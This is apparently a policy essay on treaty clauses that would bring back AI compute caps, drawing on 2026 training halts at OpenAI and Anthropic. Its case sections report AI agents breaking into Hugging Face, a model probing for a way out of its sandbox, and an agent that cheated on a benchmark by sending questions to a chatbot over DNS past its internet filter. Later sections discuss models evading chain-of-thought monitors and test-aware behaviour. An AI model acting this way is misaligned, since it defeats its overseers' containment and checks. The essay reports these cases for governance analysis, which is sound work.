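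In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then resumed each job once OpenAI judged it safe. Also in July, OpenAI described an earlier pause in the internal use of a model built for long tasks. Older models had stopped when they hit the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

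On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety rules. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The company itself decided to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

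OpenAI made the two-week halt public on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes the halt in the past tense and gives no start or end date. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In remarks to a journalist reproduced on the blog thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they behaved in ways their developers did not intend.

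During the halt, OpenAI separated its training environments more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluation in which sufficiently capable models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Under a new rule, staff have 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert is false and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

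OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments when it reported the restart four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same post, it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. Part of the evidence came from a test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave models very hard hacking tasks and recorded whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough.

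### The September incident and the wider halt

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's incident report. The agent had to work out who wrote a blog post from a set of clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the task came from a public benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's questions from the stored copy and looked for the answer there. Then it tested its network access.

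A filter blocked the agent's direct request to a public chatbot. But the training environment could still use the public Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, and the agent found a service that would forward questions to a chatbot through DNS. It sent a test question and received the answer "The capital of France is Paris", then sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from the task.

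An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run, which should have stopped automatically, kept going, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the August rule allows for the most serious alerts. OpenAI later extended the halt to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model.

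OpenAI said it stopped the work because its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the agent disproved this when it cheated on a search task. Work would restart only after confirmation that the gap was closed and more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

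Press reports disagree about when OpenAI's training pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, probably because a digit was dropped. Business Standard and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) both cite OpenAI's incident report for the date of 20 September. That date also fits OpenAI's later statement, quoted in The Tribune, that RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began.

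The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in how OpenAI's services were set up, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before restarting. It also said that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, a weaker assurance than that they had found none.

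On 22 October, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported on a pilot review of some of OpenAI's defences carried out earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its released models, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

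### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios, it withdrew the promise in February 2026, citing what would happen if one developer paused alone. Nine months later, it temporarily slowed down on its own.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, the company will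 extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company also held back the general release of some new models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

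Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The wait is meant to give staff time to examine the model before it helps build its successor. Research on alignment and security is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

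The 14-day wait resembles a snapback in one respect, because it returns with each new frontier model without anyone having to reimpose it. It would be a better precedent if outsiders could tell whether Anthropic had kept to it.

### What outsiders can check

The technology blog Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against taking Anthropic's delay at face value. It argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The blog has the same complaint about the 14-day wait, since Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as exempt safety research, and Amodei's essay does not say that anyone will check which jobs used the new model.

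A LessWrong reader raised a similar doubt in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which reproduced the announcement. The reader suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose a sham. An employee might, but would have to take a personal risk, and may not know whether a schedule changed for safety or convenience.

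Some evidence suggests the delay is real. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before listing its shares on 19 November, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. As Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the company probably did postpone some work. This does not establish the original date or how much work went ahead during the delay.

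Critics also suspect that announcing a delay is good publicity. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day the essay came out, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence either way.

These doubts can be avoided. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and staff, and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Evaluators with that kind of access could record a planned start date and later confirm whether the company had kept to it. They would need access before the delay, because a calendar inspected afterwards contains only the entries the company chose to keep.

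### How far the company cases apply to states

The September halt shows that a frontier developer can stop its most important training within days and restart it less than two weeks later, so stopping the training is unlikely to be what slows a snapback. OpenAI moved quickly because one management controlled all the clusters and needed nobody else's consent. The Iran deal's snapback takes at least 65 days, about six times as long as OpenAI's second halt. Governments could come closer to OpenAI's speed only if they already had the legal power to order their developers to stop.

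OpenAI's second halt also went further than its first. In the summer the company kept smaller runs and evaluations going, but in September it stopped those too for its most capable models. A snapback that can only restore the earlier limit, such as the 10^25 cap in the example agreement, could not impose a stricter limit the second time. The old cap may be too loose if a serious problem appears after the parties raise it, so drafters might want an option to go below it.

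OpenAI judged the danger, chose the remedy and decided when it was safe to restart. The people deciding could read the agent's logs and did not have to persuade a rival that 19 questions to a chatbot mattered, but they also gained from a quick restart. In September OpenAI wrote that it would slow or stop "whenever we find that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk", which leaves that judgment to the company.

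States could not rely on such an arrangement, because a government invoking a snapback would be asking rivals to stop too, based on evidence held on one company's servers. The rivals would want to see that evidence and, later, to have their own assurance that the problem was solved. A treaty could have one body confirm the trigger and another approve the restart, though this would be slower.

Late disclosure would also do more damage under an agreement between states. OpenAI announced its October restart 22 days after it happened. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half its top speed could perform about 9 × 10^25 operations, or nine times the lower cap in the example agreement. If a party learned of a restart three weeks late, a rival could already have trained a model well above the limit.

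The company cases offer the least guidance on whether other companies would follow. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's wider halt, and two more models on 9 November, while its own pretraining was on hold. OpenAI and Google also kept up frequent updates during the year, according to Rojas. When Anthropic announced its delay, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would do the same. Neither company's halt bound a competitor, so these cases cannot show whether a snapback would work when every party must stop together.

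These halts suggest how long a developer will stop alone. Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. On that reasoning, a company will halt only for a fraction of its lead. A government with the same fear would probably accept an open-ended return to a 10^25 FLOP limit only if it could see that its rivals had stopped too.

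## Triggers: what evidence would bring the limits back

In September 2026 OpenAI decided alone to stop its most important training because an agent had asked a chatbot 19 questions. Seven governments could not improvise a decision like that, because each would want a say in what counts as a reason. The parties to the example agreement would have to choose triggers that are hard to hide or fake before they raise the cap from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP.

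### Breaches, and dangers without a breach

Two problems could justify restoring the lower cap. One is a breach, such as a party training a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times what the agreement allows. The other is a danger that arises even though everyone complies. For example, a company might train a model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within the cap, and testers might find that it can copy itself out of the company's systems. The parties raised the cap because they believed models of this size were manageable, and the finding would show that they were wrong.

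A state could invoke the Iran clause only over "significant non-performance", meaning a breach of the deal. That trigger suited uranium enrichment, which engineers have understood for decades. The negotiators could calculate how long Iran would need to make a bomb's worth of material from a given stock and number of centrifuges, and the other governments considered the danger contained if Iran stayed within the limits. The restored measures were also sanctions, which it would make little sense to impose on a state that had kept its promises.

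A compute cap rests on much weaker knowledge, because nobody can calculate a model's capabilities from a FLOP figure. An AI clause that copied the Iranian wording would leave out the case that worries the drafters most.

The two problems also call for different evidence. Inspectors can establish a breach from chip counts, electricity use and computer logs. Establishing a danger requires testing a model or investigating an incident, usually with the help of the company that built the model. Invoking a danger trigger does not accuse anyone of cheating, which makes it easier for a government to report bad news about its own company. A breach does not show that a cap of 10^27 is too high, and lowering the cap for all seven parties because one cheated would penalise the six that complied. The parties could instead respond to a breach with measures against the violator, and bring back the limits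 for all seven only if the others can no longer train safely.

### Serious incidents

The most obvious danger trigger is an incident, in which a model causes harm or does something its developer could not stop. The developer normally learns of an incident first, because it holds the logs and public authorities can see only the damage.

Drafters could base the trigger on the size of the harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill that Politico had obtained from the company's lobbying effort in Congress. The bill would let authorities block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model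 harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

A harm threshold, such as 50 deaths, is hard to use as a trigger. If the parties count harm that a model might cause, somebody has to forecast it, and honest experts could disagree by a factor of a hundred. If they count harm that has already happened, they can check the figure, but only after the damage is done. The July break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, so it would not have met a 50-death threshold.

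Finke considers incidents as a test for lifting a cap, and rates a period without them as weak evidence that lifting it is safe. Incident-free months under a cap involve only the models already in use, so they reveal little about the larger models a higher cap would allow. A bad incident after the cap has gone up is much better evidence, because one clear failure can refute a claim of safety that many months without incidents could not prove.

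Finke also warns that someone who wants to keep the limits could stage incidents. Staged incidents could also bring the limits back after they are lifted. A government whose companies are behind could hire hackers to misuse a rival's model and then report the damage as proof of danger. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so the hackers would have plenty of ordinary misuse to imitate. Investigators may also be unable to determine whether the model, its user, its owner or its maker was at fault.

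Leading companies are tempted to log a model's escape as an ordinary software fault. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI. One of them would oblige companies to publish serious incidents that their models cause, according to the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A treaty would need the same duty. It could also guard against staged incidents by counting an incident only if independent testers can reproduce the model's behaviour on a copy of it. A hired hacker can cause damage, but cannot make the model misbehave in a laboratory where the hacker is absent.

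### Dangerous capabilities found in testing

Tests can reveal a danger before it causes harm. Testers give a model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a defended network or copying itself to a new machine, and measure how often it succeeds. The agreement would set a success rate at which the limits return.

Finke prefers limits on compute partly because nobody has defined capability levels in a way that people can't get around. Governments would also disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who attack it and the people who repair it.

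Whoever runs the test can skew the result. A developer that wants its model to stay below the threshold can make few attempts with poor tools, while a rival that wants the model to cross it can supply hints and allow thousands of attempts until one works. The agreement can reduce this by fixing the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget in advance, although the results then show only what a model does under those conditions. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects this awareness to grow.

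Amodei's principles would put part of this trigger into national law. Companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when their staff first use it, and when they release it. A government body, or testers it accredits, would examine the models. The authorities could then stop training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk, or if its safeguards fell short of the standard for its capabilities. They would not have to show that the company had broken a rule, but the trigger would apply to only one company's model at a time.

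### Loss of monitoring and lapses in inspection

Developers monitor their models largely by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned this may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computing without writing it down. If the parties raised the cap because they trusted this monitoring, its failure would remove their reason for raising it, even if no model has yet done any harm.

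Testers could measure how well a monitor still catches misbehaviour by giving a model tasks on which it is known to cheat, letting the monitor read the model's reasoning, and recording the share of cheating that the monitor catches. If the share fell from 95 per cent to, say, 70, the limits would return. The developer could game the figure by choosing crude forms of cheating that any monitor would catch. It could also train the model to write reasoning that looks innocent, which would make the monitor useless without lowering the score. The testers would therefore have to choose the tasks themselves and change them from one review to the next.

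A lapse in inspection is much simpler to measure. The inspectorate counts the days since its staff last entered a site, or calculates the share of large clusters whose monitoring devices are still reporting. Nobody needs to prove that a party used the lapse to train a model. A month is enough for a large cluster to train one well above the lower cap.

The Iran nuclear deal shows why a separate trigger for lost access is worth having. Its snapback clause had none, so a participant could only cite lost access as grounds for alleging non-performance, and other states could dispute the allegation. But if limits returned automatically after, for instance, 30 days without inspection, a party losing the race could shut inspectors out of its own sites to force the cap down for everyone. It could also obstruct them with late visas and rooms closed for repair without ever reaching 30 days. And inspections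 can stop without any obstruction, as when the IAEA withdrew its staff from Iran for their safety in June 2025. A sensible rule would lower the cap at once for the party whose sites can't be inspected, and for the others only if the gap persisted.

### Perplexity thresholds

These triggers all depend on events or on tests that soon go out of date. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits tied to a more lasting measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text.

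A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To score it, testers take text that it has not seen, note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the correct token)

A lower log-perplexity is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent. The right-hand column below is based on the same assumption.

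| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI models with strong cyber and mathematical skills | below 0.8 | over 45% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

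Pachocki argues that large new abilities have appeared as this number fell, and that nobody knew beforehand which ability would come at which score. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also thinks AI could speed up pretraining research so sharply, as early as 2027, that monitoring research could not keep up. So he proposes that developers commit not to cross an agreed line, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

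Pachocki himself lists four difficulties. Companies use different test texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect progress made after pretraining, especially from chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. And nobody knows how low the score can go, because some of the text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller and smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so equally spaced thresholds could mark very unequal gains.

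The third difficulty matters most for a snapback. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came mostly from reasoning and other work after pretraining. A trigger set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all of that progress. The post also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

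Outsiders cannot check the published scores because they come from OpenAI's internal code base, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, relaying TechCrunch. Pachocki chose that text because it is the measure his staff rely on most. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft then scored its own model on the same data, splitting the text into tokens the same way, so its 0.819 can be compared with the other scores in the table. This shows that two companies can compare scores, but Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called the access a special case. He suggested counting bits per byte of text instead, since that does not depend on how a model splits words. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

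The score has a major advantage over an incident as a trigger because developers track it throughout pretraining, so an alarm could come before a model is finished. It also reflects improvements in algorithms and data, which a compute cap does not. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, calls it "directionally much better than just compute."

The test would be easy to game in both directions. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could leave material similar to the test out of its training data, or focus on reinforcement learning, which the score does not measure. A party that wanted to bring the cap back for everyone could train a small model on the test text itself. The model would memorise the text and score very well without being dangerous. Inspectors would need to run the test themselves, using a secret text that no party had supplied.

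Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing to use perplexity together with other evaluations. They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, and they accept that applying any standard will require some judgment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki's post also leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed by IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Both posts concern a line at which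 companies would stop as their models become more capable. OpenAI has not proposed using that line to bring back a cap that governments had lifted.

### Automatic triggers in Germany and the United States

A trigger can reimpose the limits automatically when a measurement reaches a set number, or it can leave the decision to officials who look at the evidence. Germany tried both kinds within two months in 2021.

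On 3 March 2021 Chancellor Angela Merkel and the heads of the sixteen states agreed to relax pandemic restrictions in stages, with an "emergency brake". If a region's seven-day total stayed above 100 new infections per 100,000 people for three days in a row, the old rules would return from the second working day afterwards. This was a full snapback, but each state had to put it into effect. Brandenburg at first set its threshold at 200. North Rhine-Westphalia let districts above 100 keep shops open to customers with a negative test. By the end of the month Merkel was criticising the states on television for not applying the agreement.

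Parliament then wrote the brake into federal law, in force from 23 April. It worked like this:

1. The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, published the infection rate for every district each day.
2. If a district's rate was above 100 on three consecutive days, restrictions began there two days later. They included limits on private meetings and a curfew from ten at night. Above 165, schools closed.
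3. If the rate stayed below the line on five consecutive working days, the restrictions ended two days later.

State governments did not have to act for this to happen and could not prevent it. Opponents went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which refused in May to suspend the curfew and upheld the main restrictions in November, almost five months after they expired. The court accepted that parliament could rely on the infection rate as an early warning. Court review did not delay the brake, but it would have come too late to help anyone if the judges had found the measures unlawful.

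The reported infection rate was a flawed trigger because it fell when people took fewer tests, as they did over Easter, and rose when a district tested more. As vaccination spread, the same rate meant fewer people in hospital, and in September parliament made hospital admissions the main measure. Thresholds for AI would become outdated in a similar way, and probably faster. It is also disputed whether the brake reduced infections, since they began to fall nationally within days of its start.

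The American record is longer and less encouraging. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, set targets for the federal deficit that fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the target by more than $10 billion, the law required cuts across most programmes, half of them in defence. Its sponsors hoped the prospect of such unpleasant cuts would force Congress and the president to agree on something better.

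In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the trigger in the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law because only Congress could initiate the removal of the Comptroller General, who operated it. Congress repaired the law in 1987 by giving the trigger to the White House budget office, and moved the deadline for eliminating the deficit to 1993. In 1990, facing a cut of about 85 billion dollars, it replaced the deficit targets with spending limits. The deficit that year was 221 billion dollars, against an original target of 36 billion.

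Meanwhile both branches learned to make the projected deficit look smaller. The trigger depended on a forecast made once a year, so an optimistic forecast could avert the cuts, and later overspending did not trigger them. In 1989 Congress moved a military payday a few days earlier, into a fiscal year that had already been tested.

A second attempt, the Budget Control Act of 2011, did more. Its cuts took effect in March 2013, two months late, and one of them, a 2 per cent reduction in Medicare payments, has continued except for a suspension during the pandemic. But Congress raised the act's spending limits four times, with increases for every year from 2014 to 2021.

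The two countries' rules differed mainly in who could undo them. Germany's federal parliament bound the states, which could not amend its law, and the law ran for only ten weeks. In Washington, the people who would suffer from the cuts could cancel them, and they had years to do so. A treaty among seven countries falls somewhere between these cases. No party could cancel the trigger alone, but the United States and China could agree to ignore it, and nobody could make them comply.

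Automatic triggers also need a quantity that an agency can measure daily under a shared definition. The number of days since an inspection qualifies, and a model's perplexity might if inspectors controlled the test. An incident or a dangerous capability does not qualify, because somebody has to decide what the evidence means. Who decides is a matter for the voting rules.

### How often an alarm would be false

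Even a test applied honestly will sometimes be wrong, and how often depends on how rare real problems are. Suppose the parties review the evidence every quarter, with a 5 per cent chance of a real problem each quarter. The test catches 80 per cent of real problems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe cases. These figures are assumptions for illustration, since nobody has measured them for frontier models.

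Most people would guess that a flag from such a test means a real problem is likely. The chance is in fact about 30 per cent:

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.040 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

Safe periods are nineteen times as common as dangerous ones, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the real problems do. Now suppose that a second, independent test of the same quality also flags the model:

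(0.05 × 0.80²) / (0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.10²) = 0.0320 / 0.0415 ≈ 77%

Counting 1,000 review periods, 50 with a real problem and 950 without, gives the same results in whole cases:

| Outcome | Real problem | No problem | Chance that the problem is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test finds nothing | 10 | 855 | 1% |
| First test flags | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| First test flags, second clears | 8 | 85.5 | 9% |
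| Both tests flag | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |

If the cap came back in full after one flag, it would come back needlessly 95 times in 1,000. Governments would soon treat the clause as a nuisance, and Congress has set aside other automatic rules that hurt. If the parties waited for two flags before acting, they would avoid most of those errors, but training would continue during the second test, including in the 40 cases where the problem is real.

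The solution is to match the size of the response to the strength of the evidence. A halt is justified if the chance of a real problem, multiplied by the harm the halt would prevent, exceeds the chance of a false alarm, multiplied by the harm an unnecessary halt would do. If the chance of a real problem is 30 per cent, a halt is justified when an unnecessary one would do less than about 0.4 times the harm prevented. At 77 per cent, it is justified even if an unnecessary halt would do slightly more than three times the harm prevented. One signal therefore justifies a short halt that causes little disruption, and confirmation justifies the more disruptive return of the limits.

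In the example agreement, the parties could apply this as follows:

1. One test flags a model. Every party suspends all training runs above 10^25 FLOP for 30 days. Companies save the state of their runs and lose no work already done.
2. A different team runs a different test within those 30 days.
3. If the second test also flags the model, the cap returns to 10^25. If it does not, training resumes, and the parties hold the next review early.

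A run at the raised cap takes a large developer four to eight months, so a false alarm would lengthen it by an eighth to a quarter. With quarterly reviews, a provisional halt would occur about once every two years on average, and a full return of the limits about once every six. The halt has to cover all the parties, because a company halted alone would fall behind its competitors for reporting a warning sign, and the next company to find one would not report it.

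The third step includes an early review because, after one flag and one clear result, the chance of a real problem is still about 9 per cent, nearly double what it was before the first test. The procedure misses 18 of the 50 real problems, 10 that the first test did not flag and 8 that the second wrongly cleared. Some of those would show up at a later review.

The two tests should be independent, because tests that use similar tasks will make the same mistakes. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the safe cases that the first one wrongly flagged, instead of a tenth, the chance of a real problem after two flags would be only 40 per cent. The second test should therefore look for a different kind of evidence. For example, a check on monitoring could follow an alarm about capability. Staging also makes the first test less reliable. If a rival could provoke flags often enough to raise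 the false rate from 10 per cent to 30, a single flag would mean a real problem only one time in eight.

### Different thresholds for return and for lifting

Using the same threshold to lift the cap and to reimpose it would work badly. Measurements vary by chance, so if the risk hovered near the threshold, the cap would switch on and off every few months. Companies would waste computing time, and governments would waste time on disputes over tiny differences in measurement. Germany dealt with the same problem in its COVID-19 restrictions by keeping one infection threshold but requiring three days above it to start the restrictions and five working days below it to end them.

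The arithmetic above leads to a similar asymmetry. If the parties lifted the cap when they put the chance of a real problem at 5 per cent, two flags would raise that estimate to 77 per cent. Each further independent test that found nothing would then lower it, to 43 per cent after one, 14 after two and under 4 after three. Two flags would restore the cap, and the parties would then need three clean tests to regain their earlier confidence. Repairing the fault would also lower the risk, but only new tests could show by how much.

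Because of the gap between the two lines, companies would go on training at 10^27 at a risk of 9 per cent after a false alarm, even though the parties would never have raised the cap at that risk. That is tolerable if halting is costly and the next review is near. If the parties feared a single undetected failure above everything else, they would have to narrow the gap and accept more halts.

The threshold for restoring the cap and the threshold for lifting it may have to measure different things. Capability rarely goes down, so once a developer has a model with a log-perplexity of 0.69, waiting will not raise the score again. If the cap returned because a model fell below that line, and could be lifted only when models were back above it, the cap would be permanent. Altman and Brockman's proposal avoids this by using capability to determine when the line applies and monitoring to decide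 whether developers may pass it. A snapback could likewise restore the cap when a capability measure crosses the line, then lift it when monitors catch an agreed share of planted misbehaviour in models of that strength. Inspectors should test for this with cases that played no part in the original alarm, because a developer that has corrected a model against a known test may only have taught it to pass.

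## Who can invoke the return, and how the vote works

The agreement could lower the cap from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP automatically when a measurement reaches a set number. Otherwise, someone has to declare that a test result meets the trigger. The drafters could give that power to any single state, a minimum number of states, a technical agency or an expert panel. They would also have to settle whether the other governments can overrule the declaration.

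### The possible invoking parties

If any single state can invoke the snapback, a majority can't block it. A government with strong evidence and few allies can act at once, without sharing secret intelligence to win supporters. A government might invoke the clause to hurt a rival, but it may be just as likely that no government dares to use it. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection on another member's territory. No member did so between 1997, when the convention took effect, and 2025, although several accused others of breaking it. The usual explanations are that members feared counter-demands, and embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing. A government that invoked an AI snapback would also stop its own companies, so it would have even more reason to hesitate.

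Requiring several states to invoke the return together makes both hostile and justified invocations harder. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven governments independently has a 30 per cent chance of being willing to invoke it when a danger is real and a 3 per cent chance when there is none.

| States needed to invoke | Chance of invocation if the danger is real | Chance if there is no danger |
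|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 19% |
| Two | 67% | 2% |
| Three | 35% | 0.1% |

On these figures, requiring two states to invoke the return removes most of the needless invocations and keeps nearly three quarters of the justified ones. But real governments do not decide independently. Three close allies would act almost as one state, so a rule requiring three would hardly restrain them. Under the same rule, a party with no allies among the seven could never invoke the return. The drafters could require a signature from each camp, but that would give each camp a veto.

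A technical agency can read the test results itself and has no companies to protect. MIRI's draft treaty gives its agency a similar power to pause training runs. But governments appoint the head of such an agency and can dismiss one whose decisions they dislike. In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, head of the agency that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, of mismanagement and led a campaign to remove him. He had been encouraging Iraq to join the convention. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions, and a tribunal of the International Labour Organization later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The head of an AI agency who had stopped American training could expect similar pressure.

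The agency would also depend on companies for much of its evidence. In a review of Amodei's November essay, thezvi argues that a company could easily game a mandatory risk report, and that Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy a California law and another for its own use. In the same review, thezvi complains that the leading companies have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised.

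A panel of scientists is harder to intimidate than one official, and its published reasons might persuade governments that distrust the agency. It would probably be slow, though, and most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them, or recently did. A similar shortage is a concern in the United States, where the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would give licensed organisations the job of judging whether the largest developers' safety plans are adequate. The bill would also order a yearly check that there are enough of these assessors and that they are independent, according to amuseonx's newsletter article *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The article warns that a shortage of assessors would work like a ban on new models. In a snapback, a shortage of panel members would instead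 keep the limits from returning. If the limits could return only after a panel had met, a government could block them by objecting to every nominee, as Russia and China did with the experts for the Iran sanctions. A panel is therefore better suited to reviewing an invocation than to starting one.

An automatic return of the limits does not require anyone to take the risk of invoking it, but it cannot respond to a danger the drafters did not foresee. An official still has to publish the measurement that triggers the return, and that official effectively becomes the invoking party.

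The example agreement could let either the agency's head or any two states invoke the snapback. Two states could act if the head was too timid, and the head could act if governments were reluctant to stop their own companies. Either route would lead to the 30-day suspension and the second test.

### How a reversed default changes the vote

Under an ordinary voting rule, the governments that want to act must find the votes. A reversed default puts that burden on the governments that want to prevent action, so an abstention or an empty chair helps the limits return. The size of the majority still matters a great deal, as does any right of veto. With seven parties, the main options work out like this:

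| Voting rule | Who can bring the limits back | Who can keep them lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes needed to restore the limits, with a veto for the US and China | Five parties, including both the US and China | Any three parties, or the US or China alone |
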